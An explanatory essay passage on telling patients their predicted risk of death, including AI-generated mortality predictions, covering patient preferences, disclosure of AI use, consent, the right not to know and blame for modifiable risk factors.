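Some people prefer words to numbers. Schoenborn, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Older Adults’ Preferences for Discussing Long-Term Life Expectancy*, surveyed 878 Americans aged 65 or over. To describe a life expectancy of five years, 51.1% preferred "about a 50-50 chance to live another 5 years" and the rest preferred "in the range of a few years". In a small pilot study, *How Do Patients with Life-Limiting Illness and Caregivers Want End-Of-Life Prognostic Information*, participants preferred to hear a prognosis from a clinician and also receive a short written summary. A summary seems especially useful for a predicted risk, because patients may remember the percentage but forget the period it covers or the care it assumes.

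### Does knowing the risk change behaviour or mood?

Information about personal risk can help people make decisions. Cochrane's *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests* combined 41 trials with 28,700 participants, although its searches ended in March 2012. Three of the trials measured informed choice, which roughly means that people understood the test and acted in line with their own views about it. In those three trials, 45.2% of people who received personalised risk information made an informed choice, compared with 20.2% of those who received general information.

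Most of these trials were about screening for breast or bowel cancer, where people had a definite choice to make. A patient who is told their risk of death may have no such choice. Even in the screening trials, more than half of the people given personalised information did not make an informed choice.

The effect on behaviour is much weaker. A Cochrane review found low-quality evidence that telling people their personalised risk slightly increased the number who had a screening test (odds ratio 1.15). A later review, *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour*, found no effect on screening attendance and only limited evidence of changes in habits such as sun protection.

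Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined 18 trials to test whether learning about a genetic risk motivates people, makes them fatalistic because they think they can't change the risk, or has little effect. They found no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise or any other behaviour they examined.

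For smoking, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.35. If 10% of smokers would quit without the information, that interval corresponds to between about 6.5% and 13% quitting with it. The result is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias. *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases* (Law, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of earlier reviews as mixed.

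Neither review found that risk information caused much distress. Anxiety did not change significantly in four of the six screening trials that measured it. Hollands and colleagues found no increase in depression or anxiety, but they left out diseases with no known way to lower the risk, such as Huntington's disease. Someone who learns of a higher risk of diabetes can do something about it, and the danger is usually years away. People who learn that they may die within months could react very differently.

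In the glioblastoma study, 5 of the 13 patients and 7 of the 14 caregivers worried that a prediction could take away hope, but only one of the 15 surgeons raised this concern. One patient thought people might give up on treatments that could help them. In *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, some interviewees compared using an AI prediction in treatment decisions to a death sentence.

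Others expect the opposite effect. A participant in *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E*, a study of older people with kidney disease, said, "when you know you try a lot harder". One glioblastoma patient wanted a computer's estimate because it wouldn't soften the truth. These interviews show that reactions vary but can't show how often a prediction does harm. A trial would need to offer some patients their predicted risk and others usual care, then measure mood, understanding and treatment choices over several months.

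A low predicted risk can also mislead people. *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence* warns that people whom a test wrongly classes as low risk may be falsely reassured. Even a correct prediction from a mortality model can give false reassurance. A man whose predicted risk is 2% might decide he no longer needs his blood pressure tablets, even though the risk is low partly because he and similar patients take them. A doctor who gives a low figure should therefore say which treatments it assumes. The patient also needs to know that new chest pain is still a reason to call an ambulance.

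### How many people want to know?

Schoenborn and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a patient with serious health problems who was not about to die but might not live as long as others of the same age. Most (59.4%) did not want to talk with the doctor about how long they might live. Of these, 59.9%, or more than a third of everyone surveyed, did not want the doctor even to offer the conversation.

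More than half (55.8%) wanted the discussion only if they had less than two years to live. Some (16.5%) did not want it even with one month left, while 11.4% wanted it with 20 years left. If the woman with the narrowed valve had the same 12% risk every year, she would have an even chance of living for more than five years. Many people in her position would probably not want the discussion yet.

Other surveys have produced quite different figures. In *Delivering Prognostic News to Older People with Chronic Disease*, an Australian hospital survey, 33.1% of respondents were reluctant to know their survival time. In *A Strategy to Prepare Primary Care Clinicians for Discussing Stopping Cancer Screening*, 56% of American patients over 75 were at least a little interested in discussing life expectancy with their doctor. The questions and respondents differed between studies, so they don't give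 a single reliable percentage.

People often want to know about their illness without wanting to know how long they will live. *Barriers and preferences in advance care planning* reports that 90.7% of dialysis patients in an Indian study wanted information about their illness, but only 38.6% wanted to know their life expectancy. Women with advanced breast cancer were similarly reluctant in *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data*. Some thought statistics wouldn't apply to them, and others feared a figure would have too much influence on how they lived.

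Preferences can also change. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Integrated Kidney Supportive Care in End-Stage Kidney Disease* found that patients who received supportive care became more interested in survival estimates, while those in the comparison group did not. Between two and six months, the share who wanted to know about future symptoms rose from 65% to 88% with supportive care and from 61% to 66% without it. Perhaps people are more willing to hear bad news once they trust that someone will help them with it.

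Many doctors already seem to judge well how much to tell patients. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, 60 of 72 patients said they had about the right amount of information about their prognosis, while ten wanted more and two wanted less. Automatically giving every patient a predicted risk could disrupt an arrangement that suits most of them.

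Some patients dislike even being offered a prediction of their risk of death, but doctors still have to find out who wants one. Schoenborn and colleagues suggest that doctors first ask patients about their past experience of illness and whether they think doctors can predict life expectancy. People who believed that doctors can predict it accurately had about three times the odds of wanting to discuss it. If people come to trust AI predictions more than doctors' estimates, more of them may ask for a prediction.

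### Should patients know that a model influenced their treatment?

Schoenborn and colleagues also suggest that doctors could use life expectancy to guide their recommendations without discussing it. This respects people who don't want to hear a figure, but a prediction could then affect their care without their knowledge.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, and 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care, according to *Patients want a say over AI in their care* from Becker's. The figure was 81% when AI was used to make a diagnosis. Healthcare Dive reports that 53% felt they had little or no say over the use of AI in their care and that nearly half were unsure whether it had already been used.

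The main argument for disclosure comes from informed consent. *Navigating patients' refusal of information in clinical practice* (Lindberg, 2026) describes the common view that patients should receive the information a reasonable person would want before accepting or refusing treatment. If a surgeon decides against an operation partly because a model predicts a high risk of death, a patient who doesn't know about the prediction can't point out that the records were wrong or ask for a second opinion.

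Doctors use many tools without naming them, and a patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that he doesn't ask a plumber which tool he is using. This is a reasonable argument for not mentioning a program that sharpens a scan or schedules an appointment, but it is much less convincing when the tool helps decide whether a patient gets treatment at all. Some participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI in diagnosis or surgery but not in minor tasks.

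As a practical rule, a doctor whose advice would have been different without the prediction should say that a model contributed to it and offer to explain how. The doctor can do this without giving the number, for example by saying, "A computer analysis of your records suggests that this operation may be riskier for you than for most people. I can tell you more about that if you'd like." The patient then knows the reason for the advice and can decide how much more to hear.

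Telling patients about an AI prediction could reduce their trust, but keeping it secret is probably worse. One caregiver in the glioblastoma study would lose trust in doctors if they had relied on a model without telling the family and its prediction turned out to be wrong. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that telling patients that AI had helped to write a message lowered their satisfaction only slightly, but the effect could be larger when the news is about a risk of death.

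### Should a hospital ask before it calculates the risk?

Hospitals can calculate a predicted risk automatically from data they already have, so a patient may have a score without agreeing to any test. Asking each patient first would give them more control. But many hospital patients are too ill to answer, and asking someone for permission to predict their risk of death could alarm them.

Agreeing to have a risk calculated is also different from agreeing to hear the result. A patient may not want to know the figure but still want a nurse to come quickly if an alert goes off. If hospitals treated the two as the same, patients who declined to hear their risk could lose a possible benefit, such as the lower death rate in the Taiwanese alert trial.

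A general notice is probably enough when a hospital uses a score only to check on patients sooner. The notice should say in plain language that computer programs look for signs of danger, including a risk of death. The hospital should ask for specific permission before using the score for anything other than the patient's care. One glioblastoma patient worried that health data might affect the price of insurance. *Ethical and social implications of approaching death prediction in humans* also warns that private companies could gain control of such information.

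Patients who refuse to hear a result may still have to learn part of what they wanted to avoid. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* describes this argument about people with a sleep disorder that often comes before Parkinson's disease. They must understand that they are at risk before they can make an informed choice not to know more. A doctor can reduce this problem by asking patients what they want to know before any test, but that is harder when a hospital has already calculated the score.

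One participant in the Parkinson's study wondered if AI could predict how someone would react to a prediction. This might help a doctor prepare, but it shouldn't replace asking patients what they want to know. A wrong guess could keep information from a patient who wanted it, and the patient would have no way of knowing it had been withheld.

### Is there a right not to know?

Laws and international declarations recognise a patient's right to refuse information. Lindberg, a kidney specialist and medical ethicist, tests that right with the invented case of Martha, who is 76, has been on dialysis for five years and probably has less than a year to live. Martha doesn't want to hear about her illness or her options and tells the staff to make all the decisions.

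Supporters of the right not to know argue that forcing information on someone invades their privacy, much as an unwanted physical examination would. They add that the information could cause distress, and that an adult can freely choose to leave decisions to others. Lindberg replies that Martha's choice may rest on a mistake. She might believe she will die tomorrow in terrible pain, when she could have months to live with her symptoms well controlled. But staff can't correct her beliefs without telling her things she has refused to hear.

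Martha's refusal may also keep her from making choices she would have valued, such as having fewer dialysis sessions, spending time at her summer house or deciding where to die. Her sons might have to hide the truth from her or make decisions she could have made herself. Staff can't tell how long her refusal lasts unless they ask again, and repeated questions could wear her down. Lindberg concludes that respecting such a wish is far from straightforward.

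These are strong reasons not to accept "I don't want to know anything" as a final answer to every question, but weaker reasons to tell someone a predicted risk. Martha can learn that she can have fewer dialysis sessions without hearing that she has a 70% risk of death within a year. Lindberg doubts that hypothetical questions would reveal what Martha wants, because her answers might change if she knew how little time she had. That is a real drawback, but someone who has declined to hear the number and still wants to talk about pain or where she will live may accept it.

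Doctors who ask "How much do you want to know?" may get a vague answer, because patients don't know what there is to tell. Specific questions are easier to answer. A doctor could ask whether a patient wants to talk about treatment choices, what the next few months may be like, or how long people in a similar condition tend to live, and the patient can say yes to some and no to others. *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* reports that all the trainee doctors interviewed wanted patients to guide how AI survival estimates are used.

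Some families, for cultural reasons, expect to hear a prognosis first and to protect the patient from it. Mora-Delgado and colleagues therefore want developers to let hospitals adapt how a tool discloses information. But a doctor shouldn't guess a patient's wishes from their background. In Schoenborn's survey, most of the people who did not want to discuss life expectancy also didn't want the doctor to discuss it with their family.

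### When should a doctor hold back a figure?

Post and colleagues argue that the duty to disclose a prediction is stronger when it is accurate and the danger is preventable or treatable, and less clear when it is imprecise or nobody can act on it. Mora-Delgado and colleagues go further, arguing that a prognostic score has no legitimate purpose in palliative care unless it leads to action, such as a referral or a conversation.

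This rule works well for deciding whether a hospital should calculate a score. It works less well for deciding whether to answer a patient's question, because patients can have their own uses for a prognosis, such as deciding whether to write a will, visit a brother abroad or retire early. Some of the people Schoenborn and colleagues surveyed said that they "just want to know".

Post and colleagues also try to weigh the good and harm of disclosure with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's method, which considers the intensity, duration and certainty of a pleasure or pain, along with four other features. They rate the intensity of learning that death is imminent at −0.9 on a scale from −1 (the greatest pain) to 1. They set duration at 0 because the distress and the value of knowing the truth would both last until death. They note that the later philosopher G. E. Moore considered knowledge valuable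 in itself, as well as for the pleasure it brings.

The scores are only illustrations and apply to people who are almost certain to die soon. A 12% risk might cause less distress, but it is also less useful for planning. The method still shows why a general rule is difficult, because the same news can bring dread to one person and relief to another.

If a model is badly calibrated for patients like the one being treated, the doctor shouldn't volunteer its figure. A patient who asks should be told that a figure exists and why the doctor doesn't trust it. Otherwise, doctors could use the model's unreliability as an excuse to avoid a painful conversation. A doctor who withholds the figure can still say, "I'm worried that you could die from this illness, and I can't say how soon."

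### Who gets the blame for a "modifiable" risk?

A doctor may tell a patient which risk factors are modifiable as encouragement, but the patient may hear that the illness is their own fault. In medicine, "modifiable" means that an available intervention can lower the risk, not that the person could easily have changed by trying harder. In the trial of smokers with early lung disease, most people kept smoking or relapsed despite expert help to stop.

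Some people also have much less chance to change their habits. A man who works night shifts and lives beside a busy road may find it hard to exercise or eat well, and he may not be able to afford medicines to help him stop smoking. Illness can also lead to the habit that seems to have caused it, as when people with heart failure stop exercising because it makes them breathless.

Blaming a patient for his own death can also be factually wrong. Suppose a man who smokes has a 20% risk of dying within five years, and stopping would lower it to 18%. If 100 such men keep smoking, 20 will die, and 18 of those 20 would have died even if all the men had stopped. A family who thinks one of them died because he ignored his doctor is probably mistaken, although stopping was still good advice.

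However, treating people as helpless victims of their circumstances can be condescending, and many patients want to know what they can do. If doctors avoid mentioning smoking for fear of seeming judgemental, smokers lose the chance to get help. Doctors can talk about what could change from now on and who would have to act. Instead of saying "Your smoking has raised your risk", which leaves the patient to act alone, a doctor can offer the hospital's help by asking, "Would you like help to stop smoking? We have medicines that make it easier."

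People who refuse information can also face blame. Lindberg suggests that Martha is partly accountable for failing to reflect on her life and talk with others about it. This seems harsh on a woman who is exhausted and in severe pain. Her refusal makes work for other people, and they can fairly tell her so, but it doesn't make her responsible for how her illness progresses.

Patients should also see the factors that are harder to change. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, patients generally wanted to see everything that affected an AI prediction, not only the factors they could change. Participants also thought that sensitive factors, such as body weight and marital status, needed careful handling. Seeing age and past illness beside smoking could reduce blame, because it shows how much of the prediction doesn't depend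 on current habits.

### When a score arrives without a doctor

Many patients can now read their test results in an online portal, sometimes before a doctor has seen them. If hospitals add predicted risks of death, a patient could learn the figure while alone. The same interview study found that some patients would like to see an AI result before an appointment, while others want someone to explain it to them. A portal could let patients choose between these in advance, show a clear warning before the figure, and give the name and number of someone to call.

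The explanation should also be in ordinary language. If a portal copies labels from the medical record, a patient might read that "thyroid preparations" affected the prediction and could take this as a warning about their thyroid tablets.

Consumer apps have fewer safeguards. Some ask people about their habits and predict their date of death. A single date suggests far more certainty than any model can provide, and users may be unable to find out whose data the prediction is based on or whether the app's predictions have ever matched actual deaths. If a user enters more exercise and the predicted date becomes two years later, that doesn't show that exercising more would add two years to their life.

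Genetic tests sold directly to the public are a rough precedent. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop selling its kits because of concerns about their accuracy and usefulness. By October 2015 the company had resumed some of its health services, according to Hollands and colleagues. The trials in their review found no increase in depression or anxiety. But participants in several trials also received counselling or advice, so someone who opens an app alone may not cope as well.

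People may also ask an AI chatbot to explain the figure. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) compared AI answers to health questions with and without access to a person's records. An automated rater gave the answers an average actionability score of 0.15 without the records and 0.99 with the full records. Such answers could help people prepare for an appointment. But the scores don't measure whether following the advice made anyone healthier, and a personal, specific answer can still present a risk marker as a cause.

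Patients have had little influence on how these tools work. Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, reviewed 15 studies of AI in palliative care and found that none used participatory design, in which a tool's intended users help create it. Developers of portals and apps could start by showing patients a draft explanation and asking what they think it means. If some say they would stop taking a medicine because of it, the developers should rewrite it before anyone sees a real prediction.
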